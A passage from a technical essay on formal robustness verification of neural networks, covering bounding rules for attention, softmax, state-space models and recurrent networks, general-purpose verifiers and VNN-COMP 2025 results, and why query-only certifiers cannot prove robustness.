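The planes are sound, but they can be loose. Each token in attention supplies both a query and a key, so its score with itself multiplies numbers that depend on the same input. A simple product of this kind is x·x with x between −1 and 1. Its true range is 0 to 1, but interval arithmetic bounds the two factors independently and gives −1 to 1. The linear bound is worse here, because the lower plane, −x − y − 1, becomes −2x − 1 when y equals x and falls to −3 at x = 1. Neither method uses the fact that the factors are equal. Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem,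 because the factors have the same sign on each half and intervals alone then give the exact range.

Shi and colleagues broke the softmax into operations they could already bound. They enclosed each exponential between two lines, added the results, bounded the reciprocal of the total, and used the product rule to multiply each exponential by that reciprocal. This loses precision because each exponential appears both in its own numerator and in the shared total. For example, if two scores each lie between 0 and 1, the first softmax weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A verifier that bounds the numerator (1 to 2.72) and the total (2 to 5.44) separately with intervals gets a range of 0.18 to 1.36, although no softmax weight can exceed 1.

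Attention also makes every output position depend on every input position. For m layers and n tokens, the number of coefficient matrices needed for ordinary backward substitution grows as m²n². Shi and colleagues carried linear bounds forwards through the attention layers and substituted backwards everywhere else, which reduces this to m²n if only a few words change. On small networks trained on Yelp reviews, this combined method certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds, while backward substitution throughout certified 0.947 in 140 seconds. Using forward bounds throughout took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

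Shi and colleagues did not fully handle layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. After training, batch normalisation divides by a stored constant, but layer normalisation still divides by a number that depends on the input, so its output can change sharply. If a token has only two values, a and b, the result is (1, −1) when a is larger and (−1, 1) when b is larger, so going from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) reverses the output. (Real networks add a small constant to the variance, which smooths the jump.) Real tokens have hundreds of values and their variance is seldom close to zero, but a verifier's lower bound on the variance may be, and dividing by it loosens all the later bounds. Shi and colleagues removed the variance from their networks, which tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same, but their certificates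 are for a modified transformer.

Their networks classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews and of sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the perturbation set contained every change of at most ε to the embedding of one word. For comparison, the researchers searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the label. These are averages over ten test examples, in ℓ2 distance:

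| Layers | Yelp, certified | Yelp, nearest harmful word | SST, certified | SST, nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

These results are good for one layer, and even for three layers they are far better than those from intervals, which certified an average radius of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the three-layer Yelp network. But the certified radius on Yelp fell by a factor of almost seven from one layer to three, while the distance to the nearest harmful word barely changed. Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as BERT because nobody could yet verify them tightly.

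Another way to handle an operator that is hard to verify is to replace it. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes exact verification for transformers that use sparsemax instead of softmax. Both functions return weights that add up to 1, but sparsemax is piecewise linear. The products of queries and keys remain, so the solver still has to handle quadratic constraints, and the method works only for small networks. The sparsemax transformers tended to be less robust than fully connected networks of similar size, although they were generally more accurate. This result doesn't apply to transformers with softmax.

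### An exact answer for softmax

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, stopped bounding the softmax weights one by one. A verifier rarely needs the weights themselves. When backward substitution reaches an attention layer, what it needs is the smallest possible value of a weighted average

(c₁e^{s₁} + … + c_K e^{s_K}) / (e^{s₁} + … + e^{s_K}),

where each score s_j lies in a known interval and the coefficients c_j are fixed. The collection of score intervals is called a box, and a vertex of the box is a choice of one end of every interval.

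The minimum always lies at a vertex. If y is one of the exponentials and the others are held fixed, the expression becomes (cy + A)/(y + D), whose slope is (cD − A)/(y + D)². The sign of the slope doesn't depend on y, so the expression rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant. One end of the interval therefore gives a value at least as low as any point inside it, and the same holds for every score in turn.

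That still leaves 2^K vertices, but nearly all of them can be ignored. The average is smallest when the scores with small coefficients are as high as possible and those with large coefficients are as low as possible. If the coefficients are sorted in increasing order, the scores therefore switch from high to low at one of K + 1 places. For example, suppose the coefficients are 0, 1 and 4, and each exponential lies between 1 and 2.

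| Exponentials | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 6/5 = 1.20 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |

The exact minimum is 1.2. If the verifier had first bounded each weight separately, it would have found a range of 0.2 to 0.5 for each, and its lower bound on the average would have been 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.0. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of tokens.

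No sound method can give a tighter bound using only the coefficients and separate score intervals, because some choice of scores within those intervals reaches the minimum. A tighter bound requires information that the intervals leave out, such as the fact that two scores depend on the same pixels and cannot both take their worst values at once.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi added the rule to CROWN and called the result Vertex-CROWN. They tested it on small image classifiers that cut each MNIST digit into patches and treat the patches as tokens. Each pixel could change by at most ε. The rates below are shares of correctly classified test images.

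| Task | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large when there are only two classes. With ten classes, the new rule quadrupled the share of images certified at ε = 0.02, but most images still had no certificate.

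A complete transformer block adds a skip connection and a small fully connected network after the attention. For this block, Rezazadeh and Davoodi calculated both the CROWN and the Vertex-CROWN bound for each competing class and kept the higher one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, the block classified 70.8% of images correctly. Certified robust accuracy rose from 45.6% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01 and from 5.6% to 14.0% at ε = 0.02. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, where the network's accuracy was only 34.6%, certified robust accuracy rose from 0.4% to 2.6% at ε = 0.01.

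On some attention blocks, the rule did better than much slower searches. With 4 tokens and ε = 0.05, it certified 62.5% of cases in well under a tenth of a second each, while branch and bound certified 50% with up to ten minutes per case. But on a block with a skip connection at ε = 0.03, α-CROWN did better than the rule. All of these networks had a single block and no layer normalisation, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain would remain in a deep transformer.

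### Better planes for products

The product rule of Shi and colleagues uses one plane below xy, but there is a second. Neither u_x − x nor u_y − y can be negative, so

xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y.

Each plane is the better one on part of the surface. The best lower bound at any point is whichever plane is higher there, but the maximum of two planes is not itself a plane, and a verifier that kept both for every product would soon have an exponential number of combinations. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, noticed that the maximum can be rewritten with a ReLU. If L₁ and L₂ are the two planes, then

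max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + max(0, L₂ − L₁) ≥ (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂.

The inequality is the usual lower line for a ReLU, with a slope α between 0 and 1. An α of 0 gives the plane of Shi and colleagues, 1 gives the second plane, and values in between give a mixture. For x·x on −1 to 1, the planes are −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, and each falls to −3 at one end. An equal mixture of the two is the constant −1, which matches the interval bound. The true minimum is 0, which the mixture cannot reach without a split.

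This puts the choice of plane into a form that verifiers had handled for years. Liu and colleagues tried both established ways to choose α, the area rule and gradient descent, and named their method BuFFeT. They tested it on ten sentiment classifiers for SST and Yelp. Eight had 1, 2, 3 or 6 layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact 4-layer language model. They ran 140 tasks on each network, and in each task the embedding of a single word could change by up to ε in ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes).

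Their measure was the largest ε that each method could verify, so the results give no certified rate at a fixed ε. With one layer, the new method and the old one performed about the same. With six, the verified ε was up to 1.8 times as large with the area rule and up to 3.6 times with the search. On TinyBERT the best gain was about 2.7 times. The search did worse than the old plane in only one of the 1,400 tasks, while the area rule did worse in a few. The cost differed greatly between the two:

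| Network (SST) | Shi and colleagues | Area rule | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 973.5 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281.1 s |

Two limits from 2020 remained. The transformers still left the variance out of normalisation. And, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words, so a larger certified ε doesn't necessarily protect against more synonyms.

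Still, BuFFeT weakens premise 3, the claim that new architectures need fresh expert work. An expert had to see that the maximum of two planes is a ReLU, but the existing mathematics and software for choosing slopes then applied unchanged. The transformer's central difficulty, multiplying two uncertain values, also arises in the LSTM, and a good rule for bounding such products helps with every architecture that contains them.

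### State-space models

A state-space model stores its memory in many separate numbers, called channels, and updates each one by the rule

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + u_t.

The factor a_t sets how much of the old state remains, and u_t is what the current token adds. In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, a_t lies between 0 and 1. Both a_t and u_t depend on the current token and a few before it, but not on the state h. The update is nonnegative diagonal, meaning that no factor is negative and no channel mixes with another.

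Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, examine when intervals remain useful on inputs of any length. They distinguish precision lost within a step, when a verifier bounds a_t and u_t, from precision lost between steps, when the box around the old state contains impossible combinations that make the next box too large. They call a method exact in time if it loses no precision between steps.

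Interval bounds (boxes) stay exact over time when the state update is diagonal and nonnegative. In a single channel with h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + u_t, starting at 0 and with u_t between −1 and 1, the upper bound is 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and it approaches 2. An input with u_t = 1 at every step produces exactly these values, so the bounds are exact. This works because the largest new state comes from the largest old state and the largest u_t, and the interval keeps both.

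Some other state-space models use complex numbers as factors, so each channel is a pair of real numbers, and every step both shrinks and rotates the pair. A rotated square doesn't fit in an upright square of the same size. In an example from the paper, each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to about 85% of its length. An upright square must be 1.41 times as wide to contain a square turned by 45 degrees, so the box grows by a factor of 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.2 per step even though the state itself shrinks. If the input varies by at most ε, every reachable state stays within 4.7ε of zero, but after 50 steps the box extends to more than 22,000ε.

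A disk doesn't have this problem, because a rotated disk is the same disk. In the example, the disk's radius never exceeds 4.7ε. Xie and Alanwar prove that when the factors don't depend on the input, the radius is at most π/2 (about 1.57) times that of the smallest circle with the same centre that encloses the reachable states, no matter how long the sequence is. The verifier needs a different shape to enclose the state, but the rest of the method can stay the same.

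They trained two-layer networks on film reviews and put up to 4,096 tokens of neutral text in front of each review. They measured looseness as the drop in the margin that the bounds allowed for, divided by the drop that the network's gradients predict for a tiny change. On two complex-diagonal networks, boxes were loose by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ without any added text, and with 1,024 added tokens the numbers became too large to store on almost every review. Disks, with the same weights and reviews, were loose by a factor of 5,200 to 6,200 at every length. For Mamba and the other nonnegative diagonal networks, the looseness of boxes changed by a factor of only 0.69 to 1.06 between 256 and 4,096 tokens.

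A factor of 5,000 is still very large. For the nonnegative diagonal networks, the factor ranged from about 500 to 178,000 and came entirely from bounds within the steps. The methods certified most reviews only for embedding changes of about 10⁻⁸. When the perturbation set allowed synonyms, networks with ordinary training received no certificates. Exactness in time stops the bounds from loosening as the input gets longer, but it doesn't tighten bounds that are already loose after one token.

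It does make a new kind of certificate possible. In the one-channel example, if h lies between −2 and 2 before a step, it still does afterwards, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The interval therefore holds for any number of steps. It is an invariant like the ones RnnVerify searches for, but it has no limit on t and comes directly from a short formula. Xie and Alanwar extended the idea to several layers and to a passage of text that repeats any number of times, with different changes in each copy, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of copies.

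These certificates required special training. On a synonym task, a minGRU network (a simplified recurrent design) reached 83.7% accuracy, and 72.2% of reviews had a certificate for every number of copies. Two of three Mamba networks fell below 78% accuracy under the same training. The certificates don't cover ordinary long texts that don't repeat. A variant that allows any sequence of tokens from a fixed set worked mainly when the set had a single token.

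### Families of networks and the bounds that fit them

LSTMs and GRUs (a related gated design) behave differently because their gates depend on the previous state. Xie and Alanwar changed one token at increasing distances from the end of the text. Within 16 steps, the median radius that boxes could certify fell to about a ten-thousandth or less of its value for the last token, and at 128 steps boxes certified nothing. They also constructed an LSTM whose actual states stay within a range proportional to ε, while its box settles at a width of at least 0.94 however small ε is.

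More detailed bounds kept more of the radius at longer distances. At 64 tokens, CROWN kept at least a tenth of the nearby radius on every review tested, but took 160 to 181 seconds to compute each bound. Zonotopes, which are star sets whose coefficients each range freely between −1 and 1, also kept at least a tenth for most reviews at distances up to 128 tokens on GRUs and 512 on LSTMs.

| Network | What a step does to the state | Boxes | What helps |
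|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, real-diagonal S4D, minGRU | Shrinks each channel separately | Exact in time | Tighter bounds within a step |
| Complex-diagonal S4D | Shrinks and rotates pairs of numbers | Can diverge | Disks |
| LSTM, GRU | Applies gates that depend on the state | Fail within a few dozen steps | Zonotopes or linear bounds |

The table's rows don't match the usual architecture families. S4D, a state-space model, appears in two rows. MinGRU descends from the GRU, but its gates depend only on the input, so boxes track it as well as they track Mamba. Xie and Alanwar conclude that what matters is whether the chosen shape can track the update, not whether the network is a state-space model or a recurrent one.

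Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, compare verifiers by the type of network each accepts, and their table lists POPQORN and RnnVerify as accepting only recurrent networks. The table fairly described the software in 2023, but it is misleading about the mathematics because it suggests that every new family needs its own verifier. Existing bounds may already cover a new family, while a small change within an old one, such as allowing complex factors, can make those bounds useless. Premise 2 is therefore more accurate when it refers to particular operators and updates than when it refers to whole architectures.

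This correction still needed someone with the expertise to recognise that rotation caused the failure and that disks would fix it. The tests used small networks with no pretraining. Disks are also limited, because no constant like π/2 covers every case if the rotation depends on the input, as it would in a complex-valued version of Mamba. No one knows whether a shape of fixed size can follow the gates of an LSTM for an unlimited number of steps.

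## Whether general-purpose verifiers remove the need to start again

New architectures mostly rearrange old operators. Attention, LSTM gates and Mamba's updates all consist of additions, multiplications, exponentials and a few other functions. This suggests the best reply to the argument for querying, which is to write one sound bounding rule per operator and let software combine the rules along any computation graph. The list of operators is short and grows slowly, so nobody would have to start again when a new arrangement appears.

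### One rule per operator

auto_LiRPA, a library from 2020, puts this idea into practice. It takes a network written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, applies a linear bounding rule at every operator, and substitutes backwards along the graph. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce its developers' description, which lists convolution, pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks, transformers and general computation graphs. The supported functions range from ReLU to the trigonometric ones.

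α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound to this library. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for a way to use the assumptions that splitting introduces. Take the linear bound from the two-pixel example, μ ≥ 0.5s + 0.1, whose lowest value over all permitted pictures is −0.4. Suppose the verifier is working on the case in which s is at least 0. For any β of at least 0, βs is then at least 0 too, so subtracting it gives another valid lower bound:

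μ ≥ 0.5s + 0.1 − βs.

With β = 0.5 the terms in s cancel, and the bound rises to 0.1. The split alone gives 0.6 in this small network, but in a deep one many ReLUs stay unstable after a split. The verifier can search for a good β by gradient descent, as it does for the slopes, so it needs no linear program. This step does not depend on the architecture. A later extension, GenBaB, applies splitting to functions other than ReLU.

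Other teams can reuse the same rules. LeCates and Wu point out that NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with a search method from logic solvers, also runs on auto_LiRPA. The same rules were therefore used by both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which took the first two places in both the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

But a developer who can't use auto_LiRPA has to write the rule for each operator again in another library. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna, a C++ version with 20,000 lines of code, because calling a Python library from verifiers in other languages is slow and awkward. On a graphics processor, Luna ran roughly two to three times as fast as auto_LiRPA, and it needed half a second to start instead of almost five. But it supports far fewer operators than auto_LiRPA, which appeared six years earlier. Luna can't handle attention because it has no rule for softmax or for the product of two uncertain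 values. LeCates and Wu leave both to future work.

### What composing loses

Composition can also supply a rule for an operator that the library has never seen. Swish, an activation function that some designers prefer to ReLU, is x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, show how auto_LiRPA handled it at the time. The library had no rule for Swish, but it had one for the sigmoid and one for multiplication. For x between −1.5 and 5.5, chaining the two gave approximately

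−0.15x − 0.495 ≤ swish(x) ≤ 0.825x + 0.96.

The upper line is close to the curve, but the lower line falls to −1.32 at x = 5.5, where Swish is 5.48. Analyzing Swish as a whole gives a much better lower bound. Since σ(x) − ½ always has the same sign as x, their product is never negative, so swish(x) is at least x/2, which is 2.75 at x = 5.5. The composed rule misses this because it replaces σ(x) with linear bounds before applying the multiplication rule, and those bounds lose part of the connection between σ(x) and x. The same thing happened with x·x and with the softmax in the previous section.

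Paulsen and Wang measured how much this matters by comparing composed bounds with lines fitted to each activation function as a whole. They took 100 random test inputs per network and left out those that the network misclassified. Pixels could change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. The LSTMs classified the sentiment of film reviews, and for these only the first word's embedding could change, with each number in it moving by up to 0.04.

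| Network | Composed: certified | Composed: time | Whole function: certified | Whole function: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 15 s | 76% | 796 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 359 s | 72% | 814 s |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 69 s | 35% | 1,077 s |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 1,217 s | 31% | 1,163 s |
| LSTM, sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 37 s | 91% | 1,074 s |
| LSTM, log-log gates | 16% | 1,072 s | 82% | 2,859 s |

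GELU, the activation function in OpenAI's early GPT models, is another smooth function similar to ReLU. auto_LiRPA could bound networks that used it, but certified almost nothing. On the ordinary LSTM, by contrast, composing worked slightly better than treating each gate product as a whole. Paulsen and Wang explain that the two factors of a gate product are separate variables, so a verifier loses little by bounding them separately. A chain of curved functions can also loosen the bounds, as happened with the log-log gates, which nest one exponential inside another.

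These figures describe the library in 2022, and its developers have added to it since. The underlying difficulty remains, since boxes fail on the complex-valued state-space models of the previous section even though those models update their state using only multiplication and addition.

### Programs that find the rules

Paulsen and Wang's tool LinSyn needs only the formula of the activation function and the range of its input. To find a linear upper bound, it evaluates the function at evenly spaced points and uses a linear program to choose the line that lies above all of them with the least area beneath it. The curve may still rise above the line between two points, so LinSyn uses a local search to look for the largest excess and raises the line by that amount plus a tiny safety margin.

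A solver called dReal then tries to prove that the line stays above the curve. It cuts the range into smaller and smaller pieces and bounds the gap on each piece with intervals. If the proof fails, LinSyn raises the line by a millionth and dReal repeats the check. The procedure usually takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines. It also handles functions of two variables, such as gate products. In a separate comparison on the ordinary LSTM, LinSyn certified 90% of inputs in 1,074 seconds. POPQORN, whose planes researchers had designed specifically for these products, certified 93% in 1,517 seconds.

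This is good evidence against premise 3, at least for activation functions. However, LinSyn takes more computing time because it repeats the search and the proof for every neuron and every new range. The MNIST networks alone had 2,608 neurons. A formula valid for all ranges, like CROWN's lines for the ReLU, needs only one proof, after which a verifier inserts the numbers.

In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) had language models write such formulas. Their system builds on ConstraintFlow, a programming language for bounding rules that Singh, Sarita and colleagues introduced in 2024. A developer writes a rule as a few equations. A companion program, ProveSound, turns the claim that the rule is sound for every possible range into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, a general-purpose solver, which either proves the claim or returns a counterexample.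 A compiler turns the equations into a working verifier.

A language model receives the operator's definition, the grammar of ConstraintFlow and two worked examples, and proposes several rules. A parser rejects malformed rules, which a second model tries to repair. ProveSound checks whether the rest are sound. If none is, the system scores each rule by how far the true function falls outside the proposed bounds at sampled points. It then adds the rule with the smallest violation and its counterexamples to the next prompt.

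HardSigmoid, a cheap imitation of the sigmoid, shows the process at work. It is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and x/6 + ½ in between. One model's first attempt, for ranges that extend past both corners, used a single line from the left end of the range at height 0 to the right end at height 1, and gave it as both the upper and the lower bound. If x lies between −4 and 4, this line is x/8 + ½. At x = 3 it reaches only 0.875 while the function is already 1, so it isn't an upper bound. At x = −3 it is 0.125 while the function is 0, so it isn't a lower bound either. A sound pair runs through the corners instead:

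(x + 3)/7 ≤ HardSigmoid(x) ≤ (x + 4)/7.

GPT-5 found a sound rule without any counterexamples, GPT-4o needed several rounds, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed more. Gu and colleagues chose this function because, they say, no published rule for it gave linear bounds of this form that were sound for all ranges.

However, a verifier could have bounded HardSigmoid by composition. With t = x/6 + ½, HardSigmoid equals max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1), a difference of two ReLUs with a shared input like the pair in the two-pixel network. On the range from −4 to 4, CROWN's lines for these ReLUs give an upper bound of 7(x + 4)/48, which is barely looser than the direct bound of (x + 4)/7. The difference is noticeable on the wider range from −12 to 12, where the composed upper line ends at 2.5 and the direct one at 1.6. A purpose-made rule was worth having, but a general verifier could bound the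 function soundly without one.

### Who checks the rules

Proofs matter more when many networks depend on the same rule, because a mistake in it could invalidate certificates for all of them. ProveSound can check rules made of linear pieces, such as the one for HardSigmoid, but Z3 cannot handle the exponential in the sigmoid and ELU (another activation function) or the error function in GELU. For these three, Gu and colleagues checked the models' proposals by hand and wrote the counterexamples themselves, although this step was supposed to be automatic.

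The GELU rule also contains an error. Each rule bounds the output with two lines and a plain interval. As x increases, GELU falls from near 0 to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises, but Gu and colleagues assume it always rises and take the interval from its values at the two ends of the input range. For inputs between −3 and 0, the rule as they describe it puts the output between −0.004 and 0, which leaves out most of the dip. The two lines are still sound, but if the code they tested uses this interval, some of its certificates for GELU networks may be invalid.

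The limit comes from the solver rather than from checking itself. LinSyn's solver, dReal, accepts exponentials and similar functions, but LinSyn uses it to prove linear bounds for one range at a time. A proof assistant, in which a person or a language model writes a proof and a computer checks each step, could in principle cover GELU for all ranges at once.

Gu and colleagues measured how many correctly classified pictures GPT-5's rules could certify. For operators that already had hand-written rules, both sets certified the same share, such as 95% on a digit network with HardTanh. Rates for the new rules varied widely. On digit networks with three layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.005, a very small change, the GELU rule certified 94% of pictures and the ELU rule 14%. On a CIFAR-10 network with HardSwish, where only one pixel could change, the rate was 12%. The ELU rule's low rate doesn't prove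 that the rule is loose, since the network itself may be fragile. But the rule is sound and still certified few pictures, so a proof of soundness doesn't guarantee a useful certificate.

Even when a rule has been proved, the proof covers only the mathematics, and Luna and the other leading verifiers calculate with rounded numbers. LeCates and Wu therefore describe Luna's guarantee as valid up to rounding errors. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another because the two machines rounded differently.

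### Coverage in the competition

VNN-COMP 2025 is a test of how general these tools are in practice. Its regular track had 16 benchmarks, each a set of related networks and properties. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportional share, so a tool could score at most 1,600. The last column shows how many instances each tool decided, by proof or counterexample.

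| Tool | Benchmarks entered | Score | Instances decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 16 | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 14 | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 15 | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 11 | 740.3 | 1,596 |

PyRAT and CORA work mainly with zonotopes, while NNV and nnenum work mainly with star sets. The official count for CORA is 14 benchmarks, although its team lists only nine. SobolBox, the query-based tool, requires no assumptions about the architecture but entered only nine benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026.

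Two tools entered every benchmark, but this does not settle whether general-purpose verifiers remove the need to start again, because the participants chose the benchmarks. A benchmark qualified for the regular track only if at least half the teams voted for it, which favours networks that most tools can already run. According to the competition's overview, 12 of the 16 benchmarks contain only linear layers and ReLUs, apart from operations such as batch normalisation that become linear after training. Neither the regular track nor the extended track, which held the nine benchmarks with fewer votes, included a recurrent, graph or state-space network.

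The overview lists vision transformers, which treat patches of a picture as tokens, in two regular benchmarks. One has five inputs and the other four, few enough for a verifier to split the input ranges directly. Luna completed all 60 instances of the four-input benchmark without a rule for softmax, so the networks in it cannot contain ordinary attention, which uses softmax.

The two vision transformers that tested ordinary robustness to pixel changes were in the extended track. They had 2 and 3 layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN's team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately kept them small and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is easier to bound. The networks divided CIFAR-10 pictures into 4 and 16 patches and classified about 60% and 62% of them correctly. Each pixel could change by 1/255. The largest convolutional network in the same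 track had 138 million parameters, and current language models have billions.

Other proposers also adapted their networks to the verifiers. One benchmark contains networks that replace a database index, the structure a database uses to look up records. The original design was a tree in which the first network's output determines which network runs next. Verifiers couldn't conveniently handle this switch, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead. When either of two networks might run, a simple sound rule is to take the lower of their lower bounds and the higher of their upper bounds, but the resulting range can be very wide. Mixture-of-experts transformers, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, contain a similar switch.

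In another benchmark, about the stability of a drone, the proposers replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network so that ReLU was the only nonlinear function left. Such changes are reasonable in a competition meant to attract many tools, but they make full marks for coverage weak evidence that a tool can handle networks nobody has adapted.

Verifiers that enter more benchmarks don't always solve more instances. NNV entered four more benchmarks than nnenum but decided about 500 fewer instances. Some teams also adjusted their methods to each benchmark. NNV's developers chose a solving strategy for each one, and PyRAT's chose between several kinds of set. NeuralSAT, however, came second without this tuning.

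### One template for many kinds of data

NNV's latest version generalizes differently, by reusing the star for new kinds of data and adding code for their layers. For a video, the anchor is the original clip, and each generator is a clip-sized block of numbers that describes one way the clip may change.

Graph networks fit this template well because a typical layer takes a fixed weighted sum of each node's neighbours and then applies a ReLU. The sum is linear as long as the links stay the same, so stars can represent the result exactly. Tumlin and colleagues tested three graph architectures on a standard model of a power grid with 24 connection points, using ten cases for each and the same method and safety limits for all three. They also tested NNV3 on ten four-frame video clips of handwritten digits. It certified seven in about 36 seconds each and left the other three undecided because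 its bounds were too loose. They present these tests as demonstrations that the method works, not as studies of how far it scales.

Their paper also compares NNV3 with 15 other tools on ten kinds of network, data and property. NNV3 supports all ten, the broadest coverage in the comparison. Of the other tools, 13 support fully connected networks and 10 fully support convolutional ones, but only two support recurrent networks. One supports graph networks fully and another supports them in part. NNV3's developers made the comparison and chose its categories, which do not include transformers, the networks that appeared nine years ago and underlie today's language models. The paper states that NNV3 does not yet handle attention or autoregressive models, which produce their output one item at a time, each based on the items before it. Work on transformers has begun.

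Tools that accept the same networks can differ greatly in what they can prove. In the same paper, Tumlin and colleagues ran NNV3 and MathWorks' AI Verification Library on 40 problems about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which contain only linear layers and ReLUs. Both tools had a sound rule for every operator, but the MathWorks library offers only interval bounds for properties of this form, and it proved none of the 40. NNV3 proved 19 using approximate stars, in less than a second per problem on average.

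### What is left of the premise

Premise 2 would now be mostly wrong if a "good" rule only had to be sound. General-purpose libraries can bound almost any arrangement of familiar functions, and LinSyn can find sound linear bounds for a new activation function without an expert. Someone still has to add each operator to each library, as the gaps in Luna and NNV3 show, but that is mostly ordinary programming.

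Software can now find tight rules for functions of one or two variables, where a solver can search the whole range, but the harder operators combine many values that depend on the same input. Researchers found the improved bounds for softmax and for the products in attention by noticing something about the whole expression, and neither LinSyn nor the system of Gu and colleagues has derived a rule of that kind. For such operators, premises 2 and 3 still hold. A sound bound for a new architecture built from them can be available almost at once, but it may take years to find one tight enough to certify anything of practical size.

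Network size is the hardest obstacle to remove, but it has little to do with whether an architecture is new. α,β-CROWN runs out of time even on convolutional networks whose operators it has supported from the start. Better rules give tighter bounds, which leave fewer cases to split, but the worst case is still exponential. The poor scaling of white-box verifiers is therefore as much a reason to prefer queries for old architectures as for new ones.

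## What input-output access alone can and cannot prove

A certifier that only queries the network needs no bounding rules, so premise 4 is right that it can run on any architecture. But it is difficult to determine what the network's answers prove about inputs the certifier has not queried.

### A failure between the queries

Suppose a certifier queries a network at 1,000 pictures in the perturbation set, finds a margin of 0.6 at each, and issues a certificate. Now pick a picture z in the set that it did not query, and subtract this spike from the score of the predicted class:

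h · max(0, 1 − (|x₁ − z₁| + … + |x_d − z_d|)/w).

The spike has height h at z and falls to zero at an ℓ1 distance of w. If w is smaller than the distance from z to the nearest queried picture, the altered network returns the same scores as the original at all 1,000 pictures, so the certifier certifies it too. But if h exceeds the original margin at z, the label changes there and the certificate is false. The altered function is still an ordinary neural network. Since |t| equals max(0, t) + max(0, −t), the spike needs only 2d + 1 extra ReLUs, or 1,569 for a 28×28 picture.

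Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the two networks give the same answers. Exact gradients don't help either, because the spike is flat at every point the certifier queried. Random queries would eventually hit a wide spike but will almost certainly miss a narrow one. A certifier that makes finitely many queries and is sound for every network can therefore never issue a certificate. Digital pictures are an exception in principle, because a certifier could query all 10¹¹⁰⁰ of them.

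A white-box verifier avoids this problem because the two networks have different computation graphs, and the extra ReLUs are there to be bounded.

### What a limit on the slope buys

A narrow spike has to be steep, so a limit on steepness rules it out. Suppose the certifier has a Lipschitz constant L for the margin, meaning that the margin never changes by more than L times the largest change to any pixel. A query that returns a margin of m then proves that the label stays the same within a distance of m/L in every pixel, which is a cube of half-width m/L around the queried picture. The ℓ∞ perturbation set is a cube of half-width ε. If ε is below m/L, one query at the original picture is enough. Otherwise the certifier has to fill the large cube with small ones, and if every query returns the same margin m, that takes about

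(εL/m)^d queries,

where d is the number of inputs. With m = 0.6 and L = 12, each query clears a half-width of 0.05, so for ε = 0.1 the ratio εL/m is 2.

| Inputs | Queries at a ratio of 2 | Queries at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 10²⁰ |
| 784 | about 10²³⁶ | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

The ACAS Xu aircraft networks have five inputs, so covering could work for them. It is infeasible for images, however cleverly the queries are placed. If some image lies further than m/L from every query, a spike of height m and slope L fits there without affecting the output at any of them, so the certifier has to clear the whole cube. One query is enough only while ε is at most m/L. When ε is even slightly larger, no query can clear two corners of the cube at once, so a cube in 784 dimensions needs at least 2⁷⁸⁴ queries.

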